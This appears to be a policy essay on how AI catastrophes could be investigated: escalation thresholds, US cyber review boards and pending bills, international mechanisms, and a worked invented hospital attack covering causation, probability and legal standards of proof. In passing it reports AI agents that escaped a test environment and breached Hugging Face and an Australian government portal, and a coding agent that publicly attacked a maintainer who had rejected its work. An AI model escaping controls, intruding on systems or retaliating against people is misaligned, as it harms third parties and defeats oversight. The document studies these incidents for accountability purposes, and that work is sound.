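The assessor then escalates the incident, alerts other governments or discards it. In April 2026 the team applied the framework to ten incidents and varied the details to see when the result changed. Five incidents qualified for escalation, including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's model Claude and a group of Russian influence operations. Two qualified for alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three were discarded: an alleged ricin plot, a case of military targeting and a school shooting whose perpetrator OpenAI had allegedly failed to report to the authorities.

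The paper identifies two incidents that the severity scale handled badly, though it does not count misclassifications. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In the other, roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The framework escalated both after combining many small harms under criterion 4. But when the team used the scale's numerical descriptions, each incident scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the framework has no way to add those scores up. An assessor who followed the scale strictly would have missed both incidents, and the paper does not fully reconcile this with its result.

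Asking about AI's role first also creates a risk. The alleged ricin plot failed the first criterion because investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part in it and the suspect already knew some toxicology. Excluding the case may have been right, but the same rule could exclude a real AI-assisted weapons plot before anyone had examined the suspect's chat logs. When a weapon is suspected, uncertainty about AI's role would be a better reason to investigate than to stop.

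No threshold for single events can handle harm like that in the ChatGPT case, which has no clear beginning and continues every week. A fixed threshold would be met either all the time or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of harm and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. That requires agreed definitions and continuous data, most of which developers hold, and it could lead officials to accept too high a rate of harm as normal.

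Ten incidents are too few to show how often the framework would fail, and different assessors might have judged them differently. Criterion 4 does have a solid precedent in the EU's rules for financial firms, which already require firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule would count the 120 pump deaths as one case.

Somebody would still have to connect the deaths to the AI system. A doctor sees one patient with low blood sugar, while the developer may see strange commands in its logs without learning that anyone died. The paper calls this "detection asymmetry" and uses it to argue for mandatory reporting. Developers' reports would supply only half of the evidence in the pump case, so whoever applies the threshold would also need the power to obtain death records and the pump makers' data.

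## Proposed investigation boards for AI and cyber incidents

From 2022 to January 2025 the United States had a board that investigated serious cyber incidents, but it could not demand records from anyone. Members of Congress have since proposed two successors that would also investigate attacks by AI agents. The proposed boards could look for causes but could not decide who was legally responsible.

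### A board that had to ask

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in February 2022, with the NTSB as its model. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*, the board could have up to 20 experts from government and industry, and the department had appointed 15. Members kept their regular jobs while they served.

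Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to start with the SolarWinds hack. The Department of Homeland Security instead assigned it a flaw in Log4j, a free and widely used software library, and the board never published a review of SolarWinds. The department was one of the agencies the Russians had broken into, so the choice looked bad whatever the reason for it.

The board is best known for investigating a breach at Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. In April 2024 the board reported that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had said publicly in September 2023 that the hackers probably found the key in data from a system crash. It later told the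 board that it had no evidence for this, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

That correction is good evidence that outside investigators can improve on a company's own account even without legal powers. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government and had strong reasons to cooperate. A developer with few government contracts would lose less by refusing.

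Critics also worried about conflicts of interest on the board. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and stayed out of the Microsoft review. Other members worked for security companies. According to The Washington Times (2024), which reported on a Senate hearing that January, such conflicts would be hard to eliminate because experts move between government and industry and the government relies on the leading security firms.

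The witnesses at that hearing disagreed about subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. John Miller, from a trade association for technology companies, opposed giving the board subpoena power. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, thought it would help most where a company had a profit motive to protect information. The department had already asked Congress for a limited subpoena power and a permanent legal basis for the board. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have had outsiders serve two-year terms in a personal capacity alongside officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies, some of which would have been judging attacks they had failed to stop.

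Congress did not pass it, so the board still existed only at the executive branch's discretion. In January 2025, within a day or so of President Trump's inauguration, the department dismissed every member while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. The department was clearing out all its advisory committees at once, so it may not have singled out this inquiry. Four Democratic senators asked the homeland security secretary to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

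### The Markey and ROOT CAUSE bills

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. Two months later Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. The main accounts of the Markey bill are *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) and a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site for federal contractors. Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describe the ROOT CAUSE Act.

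| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Homeland Security | Independent, coordinating with the Commerce Secretary | Inside CISA |
| Members | Officials and industry experts whom the department chose | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five years; at most three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Trigger | A major incident, or a request from the president or the department | Major incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Major incidents that meet published criteria, after a majority vote |
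| Access to records | Voluntary | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information |
| Publication | Public reports | Public reports with factual findings and recommendations | Rules to protect sensitive material; oversight by Congress |
| Blame | No power to punish | No legal fault or liability | No civil or criminal liability |

**Appointment and removal.** Markey's arrangement is almost exactly the NTSB's. Senate confirmation and the party limit would make it harder for one president to fill the board with allies, though these requirements could also leave seats empty for months. A fixed term does not reliably protect members, since President Trump removed Alvin Brown from the NTSB in May 2025, well before his term ended. The ROOT CAUSE board would be more exposed to presidential pressure, because the president chooses both CISA's director and the secretary above him. Still, Congress would have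 created both boards, so a president could not abolish either with a memo, the way the department in effect abolished the old board.

A third bill, whose text Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July, would give officials even more control over membership. It would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Commerce Secretary. The secretary, the head of the standards institute NIST and the head of CISA would each select at least one member.

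Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, a majority of the board would have to vote for a review before it could begin. This would stop one partisan member from starting an inquiry, but it would also let a majority avoid an awkward one. The published criteria would help a little, since outsiders could point to an incident that met them and ask why the board wasn't investigating. By contrast, the law requires the NTSB to investigate every aviation accident.

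Markey's board could also examine near misses, in which someone narrowly averted an attack, and cases where regulators failed to coordinate. Organisations and individuals could report near misses anonymously. Johnson describes the board's main remit as hacks that AI agents carry out, while ExecutiveGov describes it as major cybersecurity incidents in general. The narrower remit might not cover the hypothetical hospital attack, because a human carried it out.

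**Access to model records.** A board with subpoena power could have demanded the training records that OpenAI kept out of the Hugging Face investigation. But investigators can normally use a subpoena to get documents and testimony, not a working copy of a model, so the final text of either bill should explicitly let them run the model under supervision.

The ROOT CAUSE Act's most important provisions are its rules on access. If they let the board request information but not compel it, the board would differ from the old one only in having a legal basis.

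Markey's bill would require public reports, while the ROOT CAUSE Act also provides for protecting sensitive material. Some secrecy is necessary because a full description of how agents escaped from a test environment would help other people's agents do the same. But the board should say when it has omitted something, and it should be the one to decide what to omit. In the outside report on the Hugging Face breach, that decision was up to OpenAI.

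Forbidding a board to assign liability does not stop a judge from admitting its report as evidence. In civil cases, American courts can generally admit factual findings from an official investigation if the source and methods look trustworthy. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that such findings may include opinions and conclusions. Congress made an exception for NTSB reports. Without a similar exception, families could probably use either board's report in a lawsuit.

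Descriptions of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on liability. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board's reviews would not assign liability. ExecutiveGov goes further and reports that nobody would face liability based on the findings. If ExecutiveGov is right, victims would have to prove the cause again from the underlying evidence, as families do after an American air crash. Congress could spare them most of that work by following the English courts, which admit accident reports but protect witnesses' statements.

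Sponsors will probably have to reintroduce both bills in the new Congress, which Markey's party will control. The Republican-led House committee promoted the ROOT CAUSE Act, but the bill has a Democratic co-sponsor, which may help it survive.

### What the boards could say about a disaster

Either board could probably state that an AI system had caused a cyber disaster. A board can find a cause without assigning legal fault, as the NTSB did when it reported that bolts were missing from a Boeing aircraft. After the hospital attack, a board could report that the extortionist's code came from a particular model and that the attack shut down the computers for three days.

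Markey's board would have more trouble with the deaths, because its engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts would need doctors to work out that 12 of the 40 patients would otherwise have lived. Neither board would rule on whether the deaths crossed California's threshold, order a shutdown or release money to the families. Either board's report would be a finding of fact, and would serve as a certificate only if another law attached a consequence to it.

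Most harm that does not involve hacking would fall outside both boards' remits. Four invented disasters show roughly where the limit lies:

| Disaster | Within the boards' remits? |
|---|---|
| An agent hacks insulin pumps and kills 120 people | Probably |
| An extortionist uses a model to attack hospitals | Probably, unless Markey's board is only for attacks by agents |
| A chatbot helps someone make and release a virus | No |
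| A hospital's model recommends fatal drug doses | No |

In the third case, health agencies would trace the virus and the police would look for the culprit, but no specialist body would have the job of examining the chatbot. This gap is serious because biological weapons are among the main dangers the catastrophic-risk laws describe.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has published a proposal for a board that would investigate AI incidents, "starting with cyberattacks". The board would have subpoena power and full-time members from government, industry and civil society. Starting with cyberattacks is sensible because investigators already know how to collect evidence about them. But Congress should include authority over other AI incidents in the first law, or the board will have to ask for new powers after a disaster that it cannot investigate.

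Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board, whose members the government appointed in May 2026, has an even narrower remit. According to UNSW's *IFCyber director appointed to Cyber Incident Review Board* (2026), the board begins work only after the first investigation and the response have finished. It does not assign blame or determine who is responsible.

The second limit could cause the same problem that chemical weapons inspectors had in Douma. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the social services agency, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, told the government on 10 September through a general email inbox. If OpenAI had not come forward, the most important task would have been identifying the agents' owner, which might have been outside the board's remit.

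### The case for compulsory investigation

GovAI's September brief begins by noting that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had breached. Reporting laws were already in force in several places, but they did not reliably reveal such incidents or lead to independent investigations.

The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Covering tests would have settled the argument over whether the Hugging Face breach was covered, since it began in one. Developers increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, so a rule limited to released products would miss the period when developers know least about the models.

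GovAI also wants independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. This would take the most important decision away from the developer only if someone else decides which incidents are serious enough. An official could choose them from a larger pool of reports, but the threshold for reporting would then have to be much lower than for investigating.

Three of the recommendations concern evidence.

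The law would specify which records developers must keep. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve records once it receives an emergency order, but by then routine deletion may have removed the early warnings. A standing rule could cover agents' instructions and actions, alerts, staff responses and the exact version of the model. It should also require copies that agents cannot reach. Keeping everything would be expensive and would mean storing many of customers' private conversations, so the rule for ordinary users' records might need a short retention period that an investigator could extend.

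Someone under attack from an AI agent needs to know who is running it. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents were attacking it, and OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. Developers could give each agent a verifiable identifier that shows who is running it. Criminals would remove the identifier, and agents that have escaped their controls might not use it, so developers also need to keep records of outgoing traffic that they can check against a victim's logs.

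The brief suggests piloting safe harbour schemes that give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports. The scope of that protection matters, because if a developer escapes liability for anything it reports, victims cannot recover their losses from it. A 2022 US law on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure offers narrower protection. It keeps a company's report to CISA, and anything written solely to prepare it, out of court, but a plaintiff can still obtain the company's ordinary business records. A similar rule for AI would protect OpenAI's notice to a regulator but leave the June alert available to Hugging Face's lawyers.

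I expect such a safe harbour would do more to speed up reporting than to make it candid. A company that knows its logs will reach a court anyway has less to lose by reporting quickly, but it may still describe them as favourably as it can. Pilots are a sensible way to test this, provided someone compares the reports with what investigators later find.

GovAI's last recommendation goes beyond what accident boards can usually do. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. After the Microsoft report, the company's president told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board described, but the board had no way to make the company act.

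### Duplication, secrets, experts and politics

The Federal Trade Commission, California and the Senate are already investigating the Hugging Face breach, so another body might duplicate their requests for documents. According to Lau and colleagues, a new caucus of more than two dozen House members also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Lawfare responds that an incident board would complement the government's existing AI centres, which have no subpoena power. This only partly addresses the concern about duplication, because the Federal Trade Commission can already issue subpoenas.

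A rule about which agency leads would answer more of it. Congress gave the NTSB priority over other federal agencies at an accident, but the FBI takes over if the attorney general concludes that someone probably caused it deliberately. An AI board could follow the same rule, with the FBI leading on the hospital extortion and the board leading when an agent had acted on its own.

Trade secrets are a more manageable problem than developers might claim. OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' unredacted transcripts, with no apparent harm to its business. The NTSB routinely handles manufacturers' secrets. It can publish one only when necessary to protect health and safety, and it must first give the company a chance to object. Model weights are more sensitive because anyone who stole them could copy the whole product, but investigators could examine them on the developer's premises.

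The shortage of experts is harder to solve. People who understand frontier models can earn far more at a developer than in government, and CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The ROOT CAUSE Act was packaged with a bill to pilot a programme for bringing AI specialists into CISA, so its supporters evidently think the agency needs more of them. Unlike the old board's part-time members, the full-time members Lawfare proposes would at least have to leave their company jobs, but they might still own shares in a developer or hope to return to one. A board could require them to sell the shares and wait a year or two before going back, though each rule would shrink the pool of candidates.

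The old board finished its Log4j review in about five months and its Microsoft review in less than eight. Before it existed, Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, had argued in R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* that "the timelines alone" made the NTSB model almost impossible to use. The board's reports came too late to stop an attack, but few people would expect an accident investigation to do that. Herr (2024) reminded senators that the first American body for investigating air accidents dates from the 1920s and that the NTSB took its present form only in the 1970s, after long fights over its membership, size and independence.

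Political control worries me more than the other objections, because it has already ended one board. It could also turn a board against the companies it investigates. On election night in November 2026, a user on X suggested televised trials of technology executives, and Markey replied that Congress would need "new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". He was probably joking, but a company that expects a show trial will tell its investigators as little as it can. His own bill would partly help, because a bipartisan board is a better place for those subpoenas than a televised committee hearing. The bill would be stronger if it also guaranteed the board's budget for several years and required an investigation above a fixed level of harm, so that neither party could choose the cases.

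### What the UN could investigate

No international body has a general power to investigate an AI disaster. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. Their job is to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and to publish an annual summary report that does not prescribe policy. Military uses are outside the panel's mandate. The panel could review published studies of a catastrophe, but it cannot send inspectors, question witnesses or demand a developer's logs.

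The national AI institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and have since renamed it to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Its members compare methods and run joint tests of models. The network has no treaty or legal powers, so each institute can obtain only what its country's law allows or a developer agrees to provide. The EU's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, is the main exception because it has powers under the AI Act.

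The registry that scientists proposed in October would help investigators find earlier cases with the same cause, but it would not give anyone the power to investigate.

The UN already has a suitable power for disasters involving chemical or biological weapons. Since the 1980s, any member state has been able to ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of these weapons. The UN inspectors in Damascus in 2013 were working under this mechanism. It would apply to an engineered virus whether or not a chatbot had helped to design it. But the inspectors are experts in disease and chemistry, so the Secretary-General would have to add people who could examine an AI model. The team would also need the host government's consent to enter the country.

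For other disasters, the UN General Assembly could create a body to gather evidence, as it did for Syria. But if the model belonged to an American company, UN staff would still need American help to obtain its records.

Countries could get some of the benefit without creating a new organisation if they copied the rules for air accidents. The country with legal power over the developer would lead the investigation, and any country that had lost many citizens could send an expert. Congress could add that right to either bill. An Australian expert would then see the evidence about an American model that had harmed Australians.

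## One AI catastrophe under six arrangements

In most of the cases so far, investigators could say what had happened long before anyone could say who was responsible. The Dutch Safety Board explained the loss of MH17 seven years before a court convicted anyone. Inspectors found that someone had used chlorine in Douma, and their colleagues named the Syrian air force almost four years later. The best findings also relied on evidence secured early, such as the samples from Douma or the blood of the C8 residents. Those who stood to lose from a finding usually disputed it, and several also disputed the body's right to make it.

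The cases differ most in how much power the investigating body had over the people it investigated, and in what followed from its findings. American courts could make DuPont pay, but the famine committee's findings did not oblige anyone to send food. The US Treasury Secretary could have changed thousands of insurance claims with a signature but never did. An AI catastrophe might combine most of these difficulties, so this section applies six possible arrangements to one invented event.

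### The invented event

A man uses AI agents to break into hospital networks in two countries, here called Northland and Southland. Record systems, laboratories and scanners stop working for nine days. Investigators suspect that the agents ran on a frontier model from a developer in Northland. Southland has no legal power over that developer.

About 13,000 patients are in the hospitals when the attack begins. About 390 would normally have died, but 530 do. Statisticians estimate 140 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 220. Investigators think there is a 75 percent chance that the attacker used this model and, if so, a 70 percent chance that the model contributed materially to the attack.

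The invented attack's death rate is realistic, but its scale is not typical. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals using claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared these hospitals with others that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The invented attack would kill more people than that six-year total, though the estimate leaves out everyone not on Medicare.

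### Counting deaths without naming the dead

If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, an interval of 80 deaths either side of 140 implies a standard deviation of about 41. A threshold of 50 deaths is 2.2 standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance that the attack killed more than 50 people is about 99 percent. A threshold of 100 is one standard deviation below, so the chance that it killed more than 100 is about 84 percent.

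These findings are strong evidence about the group, but they don't show which patients the attack killed. Of the 530 patients who died, about 390 would have died anyway. Without further evidence, the chance that the attack killed any particular one of them is 140 out of 530, or 26 percent. A court could therefore be almost certain that the attack killed more than 50 people and still have to reject every family's claim, if each had only the statistics. Doctors could improve these individual estimates by reading the patients' records. The family of a patient whose stroke scan came six hours late has a much better claim than the family of one who was already dying of cancer.

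Dividing the deaths between two countries can also prevent certification. Suppose each country expects to find 70 excess deaths, and the errors in the two estimates are independent. Each country has a 76 percent chance of having lost more than 50 people, but only a 15 percent chance of having lost more than 100. If two honest officials each applied a 100-death threshold to their own country's dead, both would refuse to certify an attack that probably killed about 140 people in total.

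### Three findings at once

To certify that this model contributed materially to a catastrophe, somebody has to make three findings: that the attacker used the model, that it contributed materially, and that enough people died. Each is more likely than not. If the number of deaths is independent of the other two, the chance that all three are true is:

- 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 52 percent, for more than 50 deaths
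- 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.84 = 44 percent, for more than 100 deaths

At the higher threshold, then, every part of the certificate is probably true and the certificate as a whole is probably false.

Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) surveys standard jury instructions from 55 American jurisdictions. In 11 of the 47 that had civil instructions, jurors must find for the plaintiff once she has proved each element of her claim, so the families would win at either threshold. In the other 36, proving each element is necessary but may not be enough, because jurors can also consider the claim as a whole. The survey's *Appendix* (2017) quotes one such instruction, from the federal Third Circuit, which requires the plaintiff to show that "what she claims is more likely so than not so". A jury there that multiplied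 the probabilities of the elements would reject the claim at the threshold of 100 deaths.

Few juries would multiply the probabilities. Schwartz and Sober know of virtually no case in which jurors did so or a judge told them to. The verdict form may matter more. Some courts use a special verdict form, on which jurors answer a separate question about each element and the judge works out who has won. Daily Journal's *The Special Verdict Paradox* gives the example of three independent elements, each with a probability of 70 percent. The chance that all three are true is 34 percent, but the plaintiff wins because nobody asks the jurors whether all three are true.

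Scholars disagree about whether this is a mistake. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) defends the element-by-element approach on the ground that the law requires each claim to meet the standard and nothing more, which makes the combined probability irrelevant. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* reaches a similar result by treating the whole as exactly as likely as its least likely element. Another approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* attributes to Edward Cheng, is to compare the plaintiff's account with each alternative separately. At the 100-death threshold, the possibilities are:

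| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model contributed materially and more than 100 people died | 43.9% |
| The model contributed materially but no more than 100 people died | 8.6% |
| The attacker used the model, but it made no material difference | 22.5% |
| The attacker did not use this model | 25.0% |

The families' account is by far the most likely of the four, so they should win on this approach. The encyclopedia credits Rafal Urbaniak with the objection that the developer doesn't have to choose one alternative. The other three accounts together have a probability of 56 percent.

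The multiplication can also wrongly favour the developer. The 70 percent is the chance that the model contributed materially if the attacker used it. An expert might instead present the same evidence as a 52.5 percent chance that the attacker used the model and that it contributed materially. A juror who then multiplied by 75 percent would be discounting twice for doubt about whether the attacker used the model. Schwartz and Sober stress that most elements of a real claim depend on each other, which usually makes the probability of the whole claim closer to the probabilities of its parts than simple multiplication suggests.

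The death count might not be independent either, since a more capable model could have disabled more hospitals. This hardly matters at the 50-death threshold, where the combined probability stays between 51 and 53 percent whatever the correlation. At the 100-death threshold, the probability could be anywhere from 36 to 53 percent, so the answer may depend on a correlation that nobody has measured.

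For damages, letting the families win on each element is defensible, because somebody has to bear the loss and the families' account is the best available. But people will read a public certificate as a single statement, and an official who announced that this model had helped kill more than 100 people would probably be wrong. Publishing the three findings separately, each with its probability, would avoid that error and still let a court apply its own rule.

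### Testing whether the model enabled the attack

The finding about the model's contribution is the least certain. To test whether the model enabled the deaths, an investigator has to work out what the attacker could have done with other tools.

One way is to run a trial. Researchers could recruit volunteers with about the same skills as the attacker, divide them at random and have them attack a copy of a hospital network. One group would use the suspected model and the others would not. Suppose 30 in every 100 volunteers succeed with the model. If 9 in every 100 succeed without it, then 21 of the 30 successes depended on the model, or 70 percent. This assumes that the model never caused anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The result also depends on what the other groups may use, as these invented figures show:

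| Tools available without the suspected model | Successes per 100 | Share of successes that needed the model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 3 | 90% |
| The same, plus weaker AI models that anyone can download | 9 | 70% |
| The same, plus a rival developer's best model | 24 | 20% |

The right row depends on the purpose. An official considering a shutdown should use the last one, because a shutdown won't stop an attacker for long if they can switch to a rival's model. Using that row for liability would have a strange result. If three developers sold equally dangerous models, each could say that the attacker would have used one of the other two, so none would count as having enabled the harm. The middle row is probably the fairest for deciding who pays, but a law should specify the comparison before an incident, since each side will otherwise choose the row that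 suits it.

A trial also has to measure how much damage the volunteers do. Suppose the attacker could have disabled a third of the hospitals without the model. If deaths are proportional to the number of hospitals disabled, the model enabled only about 93 of the 140 deaths, which is below a threshold of 100. A phrase such as "materially contribute" doesn't specify whether to count all the deaths or only those the model enabled.

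Even a good trial is weak evidence about one man. Volunteers work for a few days on a safe copy of the network, while he may have worked for months and held a grudge. The record of his own use of the model would help. If the agents completed steps that he plainly did not understand, he probably could not have caused the harm without the model. If he kept correcting their code, the model may only have saved him time.

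That history can disappear quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some business customers had agreements that developers would store nothing. If the attacker prepared for three months and nobody noticed, the first two months of evidence might already be gone. Rerunning the attack would require the same model version, settings and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). The agents' written reasoning would also help, but it does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

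Reporting forms could collect some of this evidence early. Sidhu and colleagues compare a European Commission template, which asks "What went wrong with the system?", with an OECD framework that separates direct causes from contributing factors and has a category for intentional misuse. The OECD's categories fit this attack better because, as far as anyone knows, nothing went wrong with the model, which did what its user wanted.

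### What each mistake would cost

A body that has to act on an uncertain finding can make two mistakes. It can act on a finding that turns out to be false, at a cost of C1, or it can fail to act on one that turns out to be true, at a cost of C2. If the finding has probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

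*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold of proof is 90 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as people often assume in civil cases, it is 50 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives both standards this way.

Judges have applied the same reasoning to emergency orders. *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* concerned a distributor of surgical staplers whose supplier had tried to end their contract. Posner (1986), a federal appeals judge, wrote that a court asked for an interim order should compare the irreparable harm each side would suffer from a wrong decision, weighted by the chance of that error. A plaintiff with only a 40 percent chance of winning at trial should still get the order if refusing it would harm her more than one and a half times as much as granting it would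 harm the defendant.

The next table applies the rule to the hospital attack. The cost ratios are invented, but their order would be hard to dispute.

| Decision | What has to be true | Probability | C1 to C2 | Threshold | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model for a week | It contributed materially | 52.5% | 1 to 9 | 10% | Yes |
| Award damages, if the law requires more than 50 deaths | All three findings | 52% | 1 to 1 | 50% | Yes, narrowly |
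| Award damages, if the law requires more than 100 deaths | All three findings | 44% | 1 to 1 | 50% | Not on the whole claim |
| Punish the developer | It contributed materially, and the developer was at fault | At most 52.5% | 9 to 1 | 90% | No |

Suspension makes sense only if the agents may still be at work in other hospitals. In that case the officials don't need a death count, and they could have acted on day two on the basis of a 15 percent probability. Punishment needs a much higher probability because a wrongful conviction does lasting damage, while waiting another year for better evidence usually does little harm. A single standard for both decisions would either leave the model running or punish developers on a probability not much above 50 percent.

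Posner offered his formula as an aid to judgment and denied that it was a new legal standard. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* still calls his attempt to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". The critics have a point, because someone has to assign values to the harms, and a number can make a guess look like a measurement. But officials would compare the same harms even without the formula, and writing down a rough ratio lets other people challenge it.

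Suspending the model could kill patients too, since other hospitals might rely on it to check drug doses. A second week of suspension would probably do more harm than the first, so officials should issue short orders and justify each renewal. In the stapler case, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond to cover the supplier's losses if the order proved wrong. A government could similarly promise to cover a developer's losses, which would make acting on weak evidence less unfair.

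### Six arrangements compared

The table below gives rough ratings. The speeds come from the precedents, adjusted for an event in which most of the evidence is digital.

| | Developer's inquiry | Official certificate | International commission | No-fault board, then courts | Binding science panel | Courts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to weeks | Weeks, if there is a deadline | Four months to a year | About a year, then years in court | One to three years | Five years or more |
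| Access to logs | Complete | Only if a law grants it | Voluntary | By subpoena | As both sides agree | By court order, once someone sues |
| Expertise | Strong on the model, weak on deaths | Borrowed from agencies | Depends on who is appointed | Strong, if it includes doctors | Strongest | Competing paid experts |
| Independence | Low | Low to moderate | High from the developer, less so from governments | High, if members are hard to remove | High, if both sides choose the members | High |
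| Fairness to the accused | Good for the developer, poor for anyone else it blames | Poor without an appeal | Limited | Good, since only a court can assign liability | Good, since the developer consents | Best |
| Acceptance abroad | Low | Low | Highest | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Legal effect | None | Immediate, in one country | None of its own | None until a court rules | Binds those who agreed | Binds the parties |

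### The first weeks: the developer and the minister

The developer can compare its own logs with the hospitals' to find out within days whether its model ran the attack. No other fact matters as much. If the logs match, the probability that the model ran the attack rises from 75 percent to close to 100. The chance that all three findings are true then rises to 69 percent at the 50-death threshold and 59 percent at the 100-death threshold, so a claim that would have failed when the findings were taken together now succeeds. If the logs show that the model was not involved, the case against the developer fails.

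The developer therefore learns before anyone else whether it is in trouble, and if it is, it has a reason to keep quiet or investigate slowly. It can hire outsiders to check its work, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, but it will decide what they may examine. Southland's government has no way to check the developer's findings. The best argument for this arrangement is that the developer can begin within the hour. While the agents are still moving from one hospital to the next, an imperfect answer from its engineers is more useful than a better one that arrives later from someone else.

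An official certificate could follow in a few weeks. Suppose Northland's law gives a minister 21 days to decide, as Britain's does for terrorism, and a fund pays bereaved families once a catastrophe is certified. After 21 days, some hospitals still have not reported. The estimate is still 140 deaths, but with twice the uncertainty, and the chance of more than 100 deaths is down to 69 percent. That would be enough for the fund to pay if the law required only a death count. If the law also required a finding about the model, the minister would probably have to refuse or ask for more time.

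The minister also has to decide whether to count Southland's dead and whether to embarrass one of Northland's largest companies. An official in Southland would feel less of that pressure, but could not obtain the logs. Still, a certificate can settle for everyone, on one day, that this was a single event and that the fund is open, which none of the slower arrangements can do. Families would not need to prove anything about AI to receive their first payment. The threshold for these first payments can be low, because wrongly refusing a certificate would leave widows without money, which is worse than losing some money to a wrong certificate.

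### The first year: a commission and a board

An international commission would suit Southland best. The two governments could set one up by agreement, as Britain and Russia did after the Dogger Bank incident, or the UN General Assembly could create one. It would count the dead of both countries together. The chance of more than 100 deaths is 15 percent in each country alone, but 84 percent in the two combined. The evidence would probably give the commission reasonable grounds to believe that the attacker used this model. It could report that finding within a year, along with its doubts about how much the model had helped.

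The commission's weak point is access to evidence. If Northland refused to make the developer hand over its logs, the commissioners would have to work from the hospitals' records and might never get beyond 75 percent. The developer might not take part, and a report that named it without hearing its side would be easy to dismiss. But Southland is more likely to believe a commission's findings than anything Northland produces alone. If Southland suspects that Northland's own government was behind the attack, a credible finding that one man did it could prevent a much larger disaster. The two governments could also use the report to negotiate compensation without waiting for a court.

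A no-fault board with subpoena power would gather better evidence. Its staff could copy the developer's logs in the first week, question the engineers, and run the trial with volunteers while doctors reviewed the 530 deaths. After about a year, it could publish firmer figures for all three findings. Southland could send an expert, which would make the report more persuasive there.

The families would then go to court. If judges could admit the report, each family would need to prove little more than its own loss and the developer's legal responsibility. If the law barred it as evidence, as American law does for air accidents, the families would have to prove the board's findings again.

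The case for a board is strongest when nobody yet knows what went wrong. Its findings would help the official deciding whether to keep the model suspended, the hospitals that need to repair their defences and the prosecutor looking for the attacker. The board could help all of them without first proving that anybody broke the law.

### The following years: a panel and the courts

A binding science panel would need the consent of the developer and the families. If they agreed within a few months, the panel could answer two questions that jurors would struggle with: how many people the attack killed, and how likely the attacker would have been to succeed without the model. The panel could take as long as it needed to study the second question by experiment, and could repeat the experiment with different comparison tools.

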